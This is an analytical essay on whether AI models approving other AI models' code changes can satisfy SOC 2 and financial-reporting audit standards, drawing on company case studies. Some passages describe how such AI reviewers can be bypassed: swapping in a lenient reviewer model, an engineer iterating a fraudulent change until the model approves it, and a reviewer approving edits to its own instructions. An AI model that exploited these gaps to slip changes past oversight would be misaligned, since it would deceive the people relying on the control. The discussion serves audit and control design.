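# Can AI Review of AI Work Count as a Control That Auditors Accept?

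## Controls, audits and where an AI reviewer fits

In AI review of AI work, one AI system checks another's output and then approves it, rejects it or passes it to a person. Companies use it for software changes, reconciliations and accounting entries. Customers who give a software company their data, and investors who read its accounts, cannot inspect its controls themselves, so they rely on an auditor, an independent accountant who reports on whether those controls work.

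A hypothetical company sells online storage and bills customers by usage. A coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own, receives a request to change how the billing code rounds partial gigabytes. It writes the change and opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before it is merged into the main code. A second model reads the pull request and approves it. The repository merges the change, the deployment software releases it, and within an hour the new code is calculating customers' bills, though no human has read any of it. Months later, an auditor finds "every change receives independent approval before release" in the company's list of controls. What would the auditor have to establish before relying on that approval?

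### What the auditor would have to establish

A control is a procedure that an organisation runs to prevent a specific kind of error or misuse, or to detect and correct it. The second model's approval can be a control if the repository blocks merges without it, because the step can then stop a bad change. If the model only posts comments that the coding agent may ignore, the step may be useful but is not a control. A writer in the Illinois CPA Society's Insight Magazine warns accountants about the same confusion with ordinary software, where a system that performs a calculation may simply be processing a transaction, with nothing in place to prevent or catch an error.

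Every control serves a control objective, the result it should secure, and the wording of that objective affects what an auditor needs to check. If the objective is that no unapproved change reaches customers, a model that approves everything meets the literal wording, as does an engineer who clicks "approve" without looking. But if the objective is to keep out changes that would miscalculate bills, the auditor needs to know whether the model's verdicts are accurate.

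Auditors then test the control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would meet its objective if it ran as described, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it did run as described throughout the period under audit. The storage company could fail either test. If the reviewing model is given only the changed lines, and not the price table that the new code reads, it will miss any mismatch between the two even when it runs as described, so the design is deficient. If the model's server went down one weekend in March and the pipeline merged forty changes without a verdict, the control did not operate effectively.

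For audits of US public companies, these tests come from *AS 2201* (2007), a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those companies' auditors. Under both tests, the auditor also considers whether the people who perform the control have the "necessary authority and competence". Although this wording assumes a human performer, it does not by itself rule out an AI reviewer, because the same standard covers fully automated controls, which nobody performs. Still, an auditor who wants to rely on a model's judgement has to find a substitute for a reviewer's job title, training and experience.

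Segregation of duties means splitting a task so that nobody can both make a change and approve it. GSA's *Separation of Duties in a DevOps/DevSecOps Model* (2022), an instruction from the US General Services Administration to its software teams, states that no single user should hold enough privileges to misuse a system alone. Software companies usually enforce this through branch protection, a repository setting that blocks a merge until a second account has approved it. *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* (Sathyanarayanan, 2023), written by an auditor at the accounting firm BDO, describes a common flaw in which engineers who can edit this setting reduce the required number of reviewers to zero and merge their own work. At the storage company, anyone who can rewrite the reviewing model's instructions, or swap the model for a more lenient one, can bypass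 review in the same way, so two models controlled by one person do not count as two parties.

This is why the auditor would also look at IT general controls, the controls over access, changes and operations on which automated controls depend. BDO's *AI in Financial Reporting* applies the usual categories to AI: who can access the model's logic and data, how the company updates models and configurations, how it handles processing errors, and how it builds and tests a model before release. Approving software changes is itself an IT general control, and the storage company uses an AI reviewer for this even though the reviewer is one of the systems being changed. If the reviewer may also approve changes to its own instructions, it controls changes to itself, and the auditor would want those changes approved some other way.

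### Two settings: SOC 2 and financial reporting

The storage company may face these questions twice, from different directions.

Its customers will probably ask for a SOC 2 report. SOC 2 is an attestation, an independent accountant's formal report on whether another party's claim meets stated criteria. The claim here is the company's description of its system and controls, and the criteria come from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. A type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls. A type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a specified period and describes the auditor's tests and results, so this is the report that would cover the AI reviewer's record over the year.

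Software changes fall under criterion CC8.1 of the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). It requires a company to authorise, design, document, test and approve changes to its software, data, infrastructure and procedures, and to put them into effect, in a way that meets its objectives. The AICPA also lists "points of focus" for the criterion, which are characteristics it considers important. They include processes to authorise changes before development begins, and to test and approve them before implementation. Neither the criterion nor these points specify who, or what, does the approving. Companies don't have to satisfy every point, because the AICPA lets management adapt them or consider other characteristics that suit the company's circumstances.

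EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged. That edition was still current on 1 November 2026, when Open Security Architecture downloaded it from the AICPA for its *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*. According to EY, the revision added two points on change management, one about software patches and one about resilience. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* also takes the revision to mean that companies should segregate duties so that no one can approve or test their own work. Even that reading leaves open whether a second model at the storage company counts as someone else.

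The requirement for a human reviewer comes mostly from the controls that companies write for themselves and the advice their auditors give them. Sensiba, an audit firm, tells its clients in *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)* that segregation of duties means involving at least two individuals in every code change. It treats alerts alone about changes and deployments as a last resort for small organisations. *Code Review*, from the software vendor Kosli, is an example of a finished control. Kosli requires review by at least one peer who is not the author, keeps the evidence for audit and maps the control to CC8.1. It also runs several language models over every pull request, alongside the human review.

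An auditor tests the control that the company has described. If the storage company still describes its control as review by a fellow engineer, then every change that only a model approved is a deviation, however good the model is. The company would have to rewrite the control before anyone could judge whether the new version is adequate. In a SOC 2 engagement, the AICPA also ties the "objectives" in the criteria to the company's commitments to its customers, which may be in contracts, service agreements or public statements. A company that has promised customers human review of its code is therefore bound by that promise, even though CC8.1 doesn't specify human review.

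The other setting is internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), from the US audit profession's Center for Audit Quality, defines ICFR as the controls that give reasonable assurance that a public company's financial statements are reliable and follow accounting rules. If the storage company is publicly listed, its billing code matters for ICFR because it produces the revenue figure.

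Management assesses ICFR each year against a recognised framework, usually the 2013 framework of COSO, a private-sector committee. At many companies the outside auditor then gives a separate opinion using the same framework. The PCAOB requires the auditor to obtain a written statement from management that its assessment was not based even partly on the auditor's procedures. So the storage company's management needs its own evidence that an AI reviewer works and cannot rely on the auditor's testing.

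The auditor's opinion depends on whether a material weakness exists at the date of management's assessment. A material weakness is a deficiency, or several together, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a material misstatement, even if none has occurred. For the same reason, auditors may not infer that a control works just because their other procedures found no misstatements. They have to test the control directly. Companies are likely to argue for AI review by saying that they have used it for a year and nothing has gone wrong. Under AS 2201, that record may affect the auditor's view of the risk, and so how much testing to do, but it does not replace the test.

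The AI reviewer is part of a control that other controls depend on. The storage company's billing system contains automated controls, such as a check that every customer's usage appears on a bill, and the auditor trusts them partly because the company controls changes to the code. If the change control fails, the auditor loses that reason to trust them. AUASB's *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022), a bulletin from the staff of Australia's auditing standard-setter, says that where general IT controls fail and neither alternative controls nor suitable further procedures can fill the gap, the auditor may be unable to rely on the automated controls in the affected application or on the reports it generates.

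### Testing a person and testing a program

If an engineer had approved the billing change, the auditor would test the control by sampling, which the PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a class to evaluate some characteristic of the class. The auditor first needs a complete list of the changes that reached customers. Sathyanarayanan cautions that the company's ticketing system may not supply one, because some tickets never affect the live system and the auditor has to find the best source for those that do. The auditor then draws a sample. The PCAOB bases the sample's size on the rate of deviation the auditor can tolerate, the likely rate, and the risk the auditor will accept of trusting the control too much. For each change in the sample, the auditor opens the ticket or pull request and checks that someone other than the author approved the change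 before release.

Inspecting records in this way is one of four kinds of test. The PCAOB ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people about the control, watching it being performed, inspecting its records, and performing it again. Asking people is never enough on its own. A control can be effective even if the sample shows some deviations, because internal control provides only reasonable assurance.

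Auditors sample manual controls because people apply them unevenly. An engineer who reviewed work carefully in February may have approved it with little scrutiny in the week before a launch. The PCAOB's older *Auditing Standard No. 12* directed auditors who rely on manual controls to test how consistently staff apply them.

Auditors test conventional automated controls less extensively. The standard example, which AUASB staff also use, is the three-way match, in which accounting software posts a transaction only if the purchase order, the shipping document and the supplier's invoice agree. An auditor will often enter one matching set and one mismatched set, check that the software posts the first and blocks the second, and test no further. Auditors call this a "test of one". The premise is that software can "consistently apply predefined business rules" (AUASB, 2021), so one tested instance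 can represent thousands of untested ones. A 2001 article in the Journal of Accountancy already gave the "inherent consistency of IT processing" as a reason the auditor might test less.

The light test is valid only while the program stays the same, and auditors rely on IT general controls for assurance that it has. The AUASB bulletin describes a case in which the three-way match passes its test and a control stops privileged users from tampering with it. But nothing protects the database that stores the usernames and passwords of the people allowed to change the match. The auditor may then be unable to rely on the test and may have to go through the logs by hand to see whether anyone altered the match during the year.

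With those supports in place, the PCAOB lets auditors reduce testing further through benchmarking. The auditor establishes a baseline for an automated control and, in later years, verifies that the control has not changed instead of repeating the test. Benchmarking suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program, in an application that seldom changes, with reliable records of when the company compiled the version in use. It works especially well for purchased software whose vendor does not let customers modify the code.

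An AI reviewer fits badly into both methods. The test of one is a problem because language models usually generate text by drawing each word from a range of likely ones, so the same pull request can get an approval on one run and an objection on the next. A company can turn off much of this variation, as vendors sometimes suggest, but that solves only part of the problem. An auditor can generalise from one three-way match because they can state the rule and see that every other transaction falls under it. Nobody can state the rule by which a language model decides that a change to billing code is safe. Even if the model always returns the same verdict on the same input, the auditor has little reason to expect the right verdict on the next pull request, which will be different.

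Benchmarking is also difficult for an AI reviewer. If a company reaches its reviewer over the internet, the vendor may replace the model behind the service. The vendor's control over its product was reassuring with packaged accounting software, but here it can lead to changes that the customer did not make. The instructions given to the model and the documents it may consult are also part of the control. The closest example in AS 2201 is an interest calculation that depends on the integrity of a rate table, and nearly every part of an AI reviewer is comparable to that table.

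Testing the model the way auditors test a human reviewer fails for a different reason. Suppose the auditor samples sixty changes and finds the model's approval on all sixty, each dated before the merge. That result was almost certain in advance, because the repository blocks any merge without the approval. When the reviewer is human, the auditor learns something from such a sample, since people skip steps, and can consider it alongside what is known about the reviewer's competence. The model's approvals show only that the software ran. To learn whether its verdicts were right, someone has to repeat the review, on real changes or on changes with known faults, and count the errors. This kind of re-performance was always the strongest test available, but auditors could often accept weaker evidence of a human reviewer's judgement.

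A control can also become riskier over time, and the PCAOB lists changes in the key personnel who perform it as one risk factor. When one of thirty engineers leaves, only about a thirtieth of the reviewing is affected, but moving to a new model version changes the reviewer for every pull request at once. Any blind spot in the new version then affects all later reviews. A sample spread evenly over the year would mix reviews from both versions without showing that the reviewer had changed.

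An AI reviewer has some features that lower a control's risk under the PCAOB's list of risk factors and others that raise it. Automation generally lowers the risk if the IT general controls are effective, while complexity and the significance of the judgements that go into the control raise it. When the PCAOB drew up the list, few controls combined automation with significant judgement, because software was used for arithmetic and judgement was left to people. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* (2010), on testing controls in an audit of the financial statements, also distinguishes manual from automated controls, and makes the extent of testing depend partly on which type a control is.

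A sensible auditor would probably separate the control into two parts, the gate and the verdict. The gate is the repository setting that blocks a change from merging until the designated reviewer approves it. It is ordinary software with a simple rule, so the auditor can test it once and check who can alter it. The verdict is the reviewer's decision on whether to approve the change, and existing audit methods don't work for it. Much of the evidence that companies can readily show an auditor is about the gate.

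### Three roles for AI in an audit

"AI audit" can mean several things, and people often apply arguments about one of them to another. In the storage company's case, AI is the company's own control. Management chose it and answers for it, and the auditor examines it from outside. That role is the main subject here.

Auditors can also use AI themselves. An audit firm might use a model to read all of the year's pull requests instead of having its staff sample sixty. The model's findings are evidence about the company's control but cannot be part of it, because the PCAOB defines a company's ICFR to exclude the auditor's procedures. If the firm's model catches a billing error that the company's model missed, that error counts against the company's control.

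Last, someone might propose that an AI model issue the attestation, the opinion on which outsiders rely. The present rules for ICFR do not allow this. The auditor's report must carry the audit firm's signature and state that the firm is registered with the PCAOB and must be independent of the company. A firm may use as much software as it can justify, but the opinion is still the firm's. Whether the storage company may let a model approve code for its billing system is a separate question, and a person can accept that use while believing that only accountants should sign audit reports.

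### Three positions

There are three positions on that narrower question. The most permissive is that an AI reviewer's approval is a control like any other automated control, so an auditor may test it and rely on it even though no person read the change. The strictest is that a person must approve each change and AI review may only assist that person. The middle position is that an auditor may rely on AI approval if the company meets certain conditions, such as a measured error rate, tight limits on who can alter the reviewer, and a human decision on the riskiest changes. COSO's 2026 guidance takes roughly this approach.

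## The case for accepting AI review

The case for accepting AI review rests on the wording of the SOC 2 criteria. Under CC8.1, a company must approve its changes in a way that meets its objectives, but it can choose how. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about cybersecurity disclosure, the AICPA (2022) called its criteria "outcome-based" and contrasted them with frameworks that require a specific set of controls. A company should identify its objectives and the threats to them, judge how likely and how serious each threat is, and run controls that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If an AI reviewer reduces the risk enough, and an auditor can verify that it does, the criteria don't require a human reviewer as well.

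In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) make the case for accepting AI review on behalf of their employer, the web-hosting company Vercel, where Taylor is head of governance, risk and compliance. (PRs are pull requests, and a monorepo is one repository that holds many projects.) They argue that compliance frameworks require a well-defined way of managing changes, and that manual peer review is only one way to provide it. What matters to them is that every change goes through a consistent process that an auditor can check.

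An AI reviewer has some advantages by that standard. It runs the same checks on every change, however long the queue is, and it can write down its reasons each time, whereas a human approval may be a single click. Vercel found that about half of its human approvals came with no comment. An AI reviewer's verdicts on similar pull requests may still differ, but an auditor who wanted to know why the company released a particular change would have more written explanation to read.

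CC8.1 also treats authorising a change as a separate step from approving it. Phamous and colleagues similarly distinguish alignment, which is agreeing on what to build, from verification, which is confirming that it works. They think most changes in a mature codebase need only verification. A company could therefore keep people in charge of what gets built and leave the later steps to models. If a manager at the storage company asked for the new rounding rule, a person has already authorised the change, and the only open question is whether a person must also approve the code.

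Some accounting firms describe the criteria as similarly flexible. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* leaves the company and its auditor to decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, an announcement for a training webcast, lists "control operation" among the things that companies increasingly use AI for. It does not say that an auditor may rely on a control that AI operates, but KPMG evidently expects auditors to encounter such controls.

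The outcome-based reading seems right but incomplete. An auditor who rejected AI review on the ground that CC8.1 requires a human would be misreading the criterion. But segregation of duties is harder to dismiss as just one means among many, because the AICPA defines security partly by it. Security controls should prevent or detect the "breakdown and circumvention of segregation of duties". A company that lets one model approve another's work has to explain why its duties are still separate.

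GitHub was still developing its own AI reviewer when it argued, in *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development*, that separation of duties concerns functions and accounts more than people, so the second set of eyes on a pull request could be "human or AI-powered". It based this on guidance to the payment card industry's security standard, but the passage it quotes describes a developer who has a powerful account for development and a weaker one for the live system. That rule limits one person's privileges and doesn't address who may review that person's code.

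Because CC8.1 requires a result, it also puts the burden on the company to show that its reviewer produces that result. If it required a human reviewer, a company could comply just by having one. This burden of proof is why the figures that companies publish about AI review are so important to the argument.

The criteria may also change soon. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), the AICPA is taking comments on a revised draft until 15 January 2027. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports a separate proposal on how companies must describe their systems in a SOC 2 report. KPMG expects the new criteria to include considerations specific to AI, so an argument based on what CC8.1 omits may not hold for long.

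### Models that review the code

In *AI is approving our pull requests*, Intercom, a customer-service software company, reports that coding agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, too many for its engineers to review properly. Its review agent divides the job among sub-agents, separate AI processes that each check one thing. One judges whether the author has described the problem well, another checks that the change does what the description says, and others look for logical errors, safety problems and known bad patterns.

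The agent also checks how a change affects the rest of the code. When Intercom tried it on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line text edit. The engineers thought this was a false alarm until they found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the codebase. A human reviewer would probably have caught that only if they had recently worked on the validation code.

Intercom restricts what the agent may approve. The agent turns down large changes and tells engineers to break them up. Any engineer can ask for a human review instead, and the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back. Under these rules, the agent evaluates 60% of all pull requests and approves about 19% with no human reviewer.

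Intercom began with a pilot of over 100 pull requests and reverted, or undid, none of them. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, the AI model Claude wrote the code for 497 pull requests, and the review agent approved and shipped them. Intercom does not report separately how many of those 497 were reverted.

The pilot was too small to establish much. Intercom's revert rate for AI-written backend code is 0.53%. If the pilot's changes carried the same risk, 100 of them would produce no reverts about 59% of the time. The result makes it unlikely that the agent was approving many changes that engineers would soon have to undo, but it doesn't show whether the agent is an excellent reviewer or a mediocre one.

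Intercom reports a revert rate of 5.39% for human-written backend code, compared with the 0.53% for AI-written code. For frontend code, the rates are 2.00% and 0.22%. The company takes this as evidence that its AI reviewer's standards are at least as high as those of its human reviewers. But these rates compare AI-written with human-written code, regardless of who approved it. Agents drive 93% of Intercom's pull requests and AI approves only 19%, so if the figures cover roughly the same period, people presumably approved most of the AI-written code behind the 0.53%. Human review may therefore explain part of the low rate. Engineers may also keep the difficult changes for themselves, which would raise the revert rate for human-written code however carefully anyone reviewed it. To support its claim, Intercom would need to compare AI-approved with human-approved changes of similar difficulty,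 and it has not published such a comparison.

The company also reports that downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Customers care more about downtime than about reverts. But these changes happened during a nine-month effort to double the productivity of the whole research and development organisation, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from AI approval.

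Two other companies report similar results with less detail. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes a system at Customer.io, which makes customer messaging software. The system rates the complexity of a change, raises the rating if the change touches something like authentication, and only then considers whether the tests and other safeguards are good enough for approval. Customer.io counted over 500 AI-approved pull requests in three months with no production incidents. The AI approves more than 60% of all pull requests, and those merge in a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours before. Bates does not discuss auditors.

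*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) covers the first two weeks of AI review at Rewind, which backs up other companies' data. For one of those weeks, the AI's verdicts had no effect. A dozen or more specialist AI reviewers examine each change, and a conventional program applies fixed rules to their findings to decide the outcome. About 40% of pull requests qualified for approval by AI alone, and Rewind has linked no reverts or incidents to them. North calls the numbers directional and adds that many of the approved changes only moved a service to a newer version of an internal library, which Rewind had already tested.

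When people at Rewind also reviewed a change that the AI had approved, they agreed with the approval about 99% of the time. This is limited evidence that the AI reviews well, because people approve nearly all easy changes anyway. At Vercel, reviewers asked for changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. A program that approved all of those pull requests without reading them would match the reviewers' decisions almost as often as Rewind's AI does.

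Rewind and Intercom also disagree about segregation of duties. Rewind's AI may approve a change that a bot wrote, but a person has to merge it and becomes accountable for it. North gives CC8.1 as the reason, and he considers it unacceptable for an AI to write, review and ship a change with no human checkpoint. Intercom also says it works to SOC 2, and 497 of its changes went out that way. Both arrangements may be compatible with CC8.1, but the two companies don't agree on what it requires.

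### A model that sorts changes by risk

Vercel's experiment is better documented, but it tested something else. The company uses Google's Gemini model to read each pull request and label it high or low risk. High-risk changes, including those to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure, need human approval. Vercel's software automatically approves low-risk changes, including those to styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off. Fixed rules also require human approval for any change that affects 100 or more files or protected parts of the code.

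Phamous and colleagues write that an agent "reviews and merges" the low-risk changes, but the model they describe sorts changes by risk and does not check them for correctness. A styling change that makes a button unreadable is still low-risk, so it gets approved. Vercel has automated something closer to a standing permission for certain kinds of change than to a review. CC8.1 may well allow that, since a company can decide that some changes need less scrutiny. But because no AI reviewed code in this experiment, Vercel's results can't show that AI is good at reviewing it.

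An auditor would look for dangerous changes that the model labels low risk. Vercel tuned the model to err towards the high label, and it gives that label to 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes. Vercel's policy always requires a human for both categories, including the 7% and 8% that the model did not label high risk. Some of those changes may have been harmless, and the fixed rules may have caught others. But if the control objective is for a person to approve every security change, the auditor would want to know what happened to that 8%.

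Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model only labelled changes, and the company spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions until the labels were accurate enough. In the second, the system posted each label with its reasons so that engineers could dispute them. A low-risk label replaced human approval only in the third phase.

Vercel also decided in advance to end the experiment if reverts rose above 5.1%, three times the usual rate, if rollbacks of live deployments passed 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the system. Setting limits beforehand is good practice, because a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the data can always pass. But the limit on reverts was very loose for changes this simple. It would have allowed 34 reverts among the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, while the rate for reviewed low-risk changes implies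 two or three. Vercel also held the results to a stricter 1% threshold.

Vercel reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that a person reviewed. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference, which is true but weaker than it may sound. If review had no effect and the two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 changes, both would land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The data also don't rule out that skipping review does harm, because Vercel estimates that the true revert rate for skipped changes could be as high as 0.6%, compared with the 0.39% observed for reviewed changes.

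The reviewed and unreviewed changes were not comparable. Developers could still ask for a review of a low-risk change, and 43% of those changes got one. Some teams like reviewing each other's work, but other developers may have asked because they were unsure of their code. In that case, the reviewed group contained more doubtful changes, and its two reverts are weak evidence about the effect of review. Vercel could have avoided this problem by randomly choosing which low-risk changes needed a reviewer.

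That 43% is also hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 58%. If people reviewed 43% of low-risk changes, then 57% of those changes skipped human review. The share of all changes that skipped it should be even lower, because high-risk changes always get human review. The 58% may come from a later period, or it may be a share of low-risk changes only.

Vercel's other results are more encouraging. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9, and Vercel traced none of them to an automatically approved change. The one rollback connected to an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled the change high risk, and a person then approved it.

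People also reached large high-risk changes after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. If those figures hold up, they may be Vercel's best argument, because a company that cares about outcomes should want its reviewers to focus on the changes that could do damage. It is uncertain, though, why reviews raised more security concerns. Vercel attributes the 27.2% to "stage 2". If that means the second phase, people were still reviewing everything at the time, so the visible warnings are a more likely explanation than the time reviewers saved.

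### What the outcome figures leave out

All of these companies measure success by reverts or incidents, and both depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. Suppose the storage company's new code rounds every partial gigabyte up when the contract says to round to the nearest one. Nothing crashes, and each customer pays a few cents too much. The mistake could survive for months without a revert, and so could a security hole that nobody has yet exploited. Engineers who notice a fault often fix it with a further change instead of undoing the original, so a count of reverts misses those faults too. The count also includes some reverts that have nothing to do with errors, because companies withdraw features they no longer want.

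Counts of reverts miss the errors that concern an auditor examining financial reporting, so a year without reverts could not replace a direct test of whether the reviewer catches those errors.

The figures also come mostly from easy changes. Intercom's agent turns down large ones, Vercel's system sends anything involving payments to a person, Customer.io escalates architectural and infrastructure changes, and Rewind requires a person for authentication, secrets and encryption. These policies are sensible, but they mean that a low revert rate among AI-approved changes is partly due to which changes the AI was allowed to approve. The same rate can't be assumed for the changes it wasn't allowed to approve.

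Vercel would have sent the storage company's rounding change to a human. Intercom's agent might have approved it, since the change is small and Intercom doesn't list any subjects that are off limits. So the published results offer little support for letting AI alone approve billing code. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that an auditor has little reason to insist on human approval for documentation, styling and similar changes, where mistakes are usually visible, easy to undo and unlikely to affect the accounts or customers' data.

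### What auditors have said

Intercom is the only one of the four companies to name its auditor. It writes that it "engaged" the audit firm Schellman before expanding the system, and worked with the firm "to confirm" that its automated review and the resulting evidence meet the requirements of SOC 2 and other frameworks. Confirmation was the stated purpose of that work, but Intercom doesn't quote a conclusion from Schellman. It also says it wants to "help prove" that AI-driven change management can meet the standards of human-driven processes, which suggests it considers the question open.

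Early discussions like these help the company learn what evidence its auditor will ask for and rewrite its description of the control before the audit period begins. But an auditor who finds a design reasonable in a meeting hasn't yet tested it.

Schellman's *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026) reports that the AICPA has issued nothing authoritative on AI. According to Schellman, the attestation standards recognise no departure from normal procedure when a system uses AI. Schellman's auditors would assess the risk, plan their work around it and gather enough evidence for an opinion, as they would with any other system. This implies no special rule against an AI reviewer, so it is compatible with accepting one. But Schellman is writing about companies whose products or operations use AI, and does not mention AI that approves software changes.

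The firm is much more cautious about financial statements. It advises companies to avoid using AI to directly support producing them, reasoning that AI often gives a "best guess" where the accounts need a correct answer every time. An AI reviewer of billing code is less directly involved, since it checks the program that calculates revenue and doesn't calculate anything itself. Still, the firm's advice gives little support for extending an argument about SOC 2 to a financial audit.

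The other companies offer less evidence. Phamous and colleagues state that Vercel maintained its SOC 2 compliance throughout, but they don't name an auditor or quote an audit opinion. At Rewind, North's team prepared two documents for auditors: a risk assessment and a table that matches each requirement to a system feature and the evidence for it. North doesn't report what any auditor thought of them.

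The best confirmation that auditors accept AI review would be a type 2 SOC 2 report that names AI approval as the control, describes how the auditor tested it and gives the results. No such report appears to be public, but one may exist, because companies usually share SOC 2 reports with customers on request rather than publishing them. A SOC 3 report, the public version, would not settle the question because it gives the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests.

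A company's statement that it has passed an audit is even weaker evidence. Amp's *Security Reference* describes the company's coding agent as "SOC 2 Type II certified", and many software companies make similar statements. A reader can't tell from this who or what approved the company's changes, or whether the auditor looked at more than the setting that blocks unapproved merges. Even a favourable audit opinion on a company known to use AI review would leave some doubt, because the auditor might have relied on other controls, such as automated tests and monitoring after release, to conclude that the company met CC8.1.

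Companies considering AI review have been looking for the same confirmation. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked other users of Vanta, whose software tracks compliance, whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit without human approvers for some changes, and what evidence the auditor had required. RK also needed to stop Vanta's pull request approval test from flagging every automated merge as a failure.

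## The case for requiring a person to approve

People who want a human to approve every change usually give one of three reasons. Some want a person to be accountable for the change, and others want a person to have understood it. A third group holds that no AI system can establish its own reliability, so someone outside the system has to. These reasons support different rules, since an engineer who approves changes without reading them might satisfy the first group but not the second.

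### Someone to answer for the change

Wagner (2026), in *AI Can Model Behavior — But It Can't Bear Responsibility*, warns accountants that people easily mistake a system that sounds human for one that can be responsible. The software blog tianpan.co makes a similar point about code review, which it says matters to compliance more as "a chain of human accountability" than as a second pair of eyes.

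At the storage company, that chain would matter most after a mistake. If the new rounding rule overcharges customers, managers can ask the engineer who approved it what she checked, and they can retrain or dismiss her. If a model had approved the rule, they could question it, but its answer would be newly generated text that may not describe how it reached the verdict. They could also replace the model, but the prospect of replacement presumably wouldn't have made it more careful.

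Accountability also helps against fraud. Kosli describes peer review as an essential protection against insider threats, or harm by a company's own staff. An engineer who wants to skim money from customers' bills has to deceive a colleague or recruit one who will risk their job. If the reviewer is a model, the engineer only has to find a version of the change that it approves, and may be able to test versions privately on the same model. However, a model won't approve a change as a favour to a friend or out of fear of a senior manager.

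Accountability is a good reason to have a responsible person, but a weaker reason to have that person approve each change. A finance chief answers for accounts that contain millions of entries she has never seen. Blame also improves review only if the approver had enough time and knowledge to find the fault. If managers give an engineer a hundred AI-written changes a day, she will approve most of them on trust. Punishing her for one bad change won't make the next hundred safer, and it may even protect the managers who set her workload.

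### Whether approval shows understanding

According to tianpan.co, CC8.1 and similar rules rest on the assumption that whoever approved a change understood it. The blog gives the example of a developer who asks an AI assistant for software that handles health data. The assistant produces 300 lines of code and the tests for it. The developer finds the code plausible, the tests pass, and a colleague approves the change. The log lists two engineers, but neither thought through who could access the data.

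The blog overstates the SOC 2 criteria when it says they require "authorized personnel" to review all code changes. CC8.1 contains no such wording. But the blog may well be right about what auditors have assumed when they saw an engineer's name beside an approval.

Proof that a reviewer is competent usually stands in for proof that she understood the change. The PCAOB has auditors consider whether the people who perform a control are competent, and Kosli requires a reviewer "capable of understanding the change and its associated risks". An auditor can check a reviewer's training and role, but it is much harder to establish whether she understood a particular pull request, especially if she approved it without comment, as with about half of the approvals at Vercel. The approval record alone also doesn't show how often human reviewers catch faults.

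A human approver's understanding is still valuable. An approver who knows the customer contract might notice that the code rounds up when the contract says to round to the nearest gigabyte. The company could reduce that advantage by giving the model the contract, but it would be harder to replace what engineers learn by reviewing. When bills go wrong at night, someone has to know how the billing code works, and a company whose engineers have never read it will depend on AI to explain it. Kosli treats code review as its main way of sharing knowledge among developers. A company could teach its engineers the billing system in other ways, but it would have to do so deliberately.

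The remedy tianpan.co proposes is more modest than its diagnosis. It advises companies to record what people evaluated, such as whether a change stayed within the expected parts of the system and followed the required access patterns. It also recommends running automated compliance checks before human review, so that people read flagged results instead of raw code. These records would be more accurate than a bare approval, but a company relying on them could no longer claim that the approver followed the code's logic, and the rounding could still be wrong.

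Most approval rules therefore don't meet the conditions that the understanding argument depends on. The argument makes sense for billing code if the company can show that the approver knows the system and has time to read the change. It offers little support for a rule that a person must click to approve every change.

### A system that vouches for itself

The argument against self-certification comes from accountancy. Accounting Today's *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why* was the first of four opinion articles in 2026, apparently all by the AI researcher Jim Germer. He starts with the crash of 1929, which he blames partly on companies certifying themselves. The public then demanded independent verification, and the accounting profession responded by developing the standardised audit opinion.

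He thinks AI is now in the position company accounts were in before the crash. The developer decides what "reliable" means, trains the system to meet that definition, evaluates it and reports the results. An auditor must be independent of the organisation, have unrestricted access to its records and apply a standard set by someone else. He finds that AI developers' checks on their own systems meet none of these conditions, and he calls this arrangement "a closed loop". He would treat whatever an AI system reports about its own reliability as a management representation, the auditor's term for a claim by the company that still needs evidence.

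That last point is sound, but it applies to people too. If the storage company's reviewing model reports that it is 99% accurate, the auditor still doesn't know how accurate it is. An engineer's assurance that she reviews carefully is also only a claim. In both cases, someone else has to compare the reviewer's verdicts with the right answers, which an outsider can do even though the reviewer can't.

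Some of the series' own evidence fails this test. The third article, Accounting Today's *The AI Pecora Moment*, describes how its writer separately questioned systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He presents one system's statement that he could not "fully verify that I am reliable" as a forensic finding. But if a system's statements about its own reliability aren't evidence, neither is this one. He also warns that similarly trained systems produce correlated outputs, so that "Agreement is not independence", but then treats the agreement of all three as if it came from independent sources.

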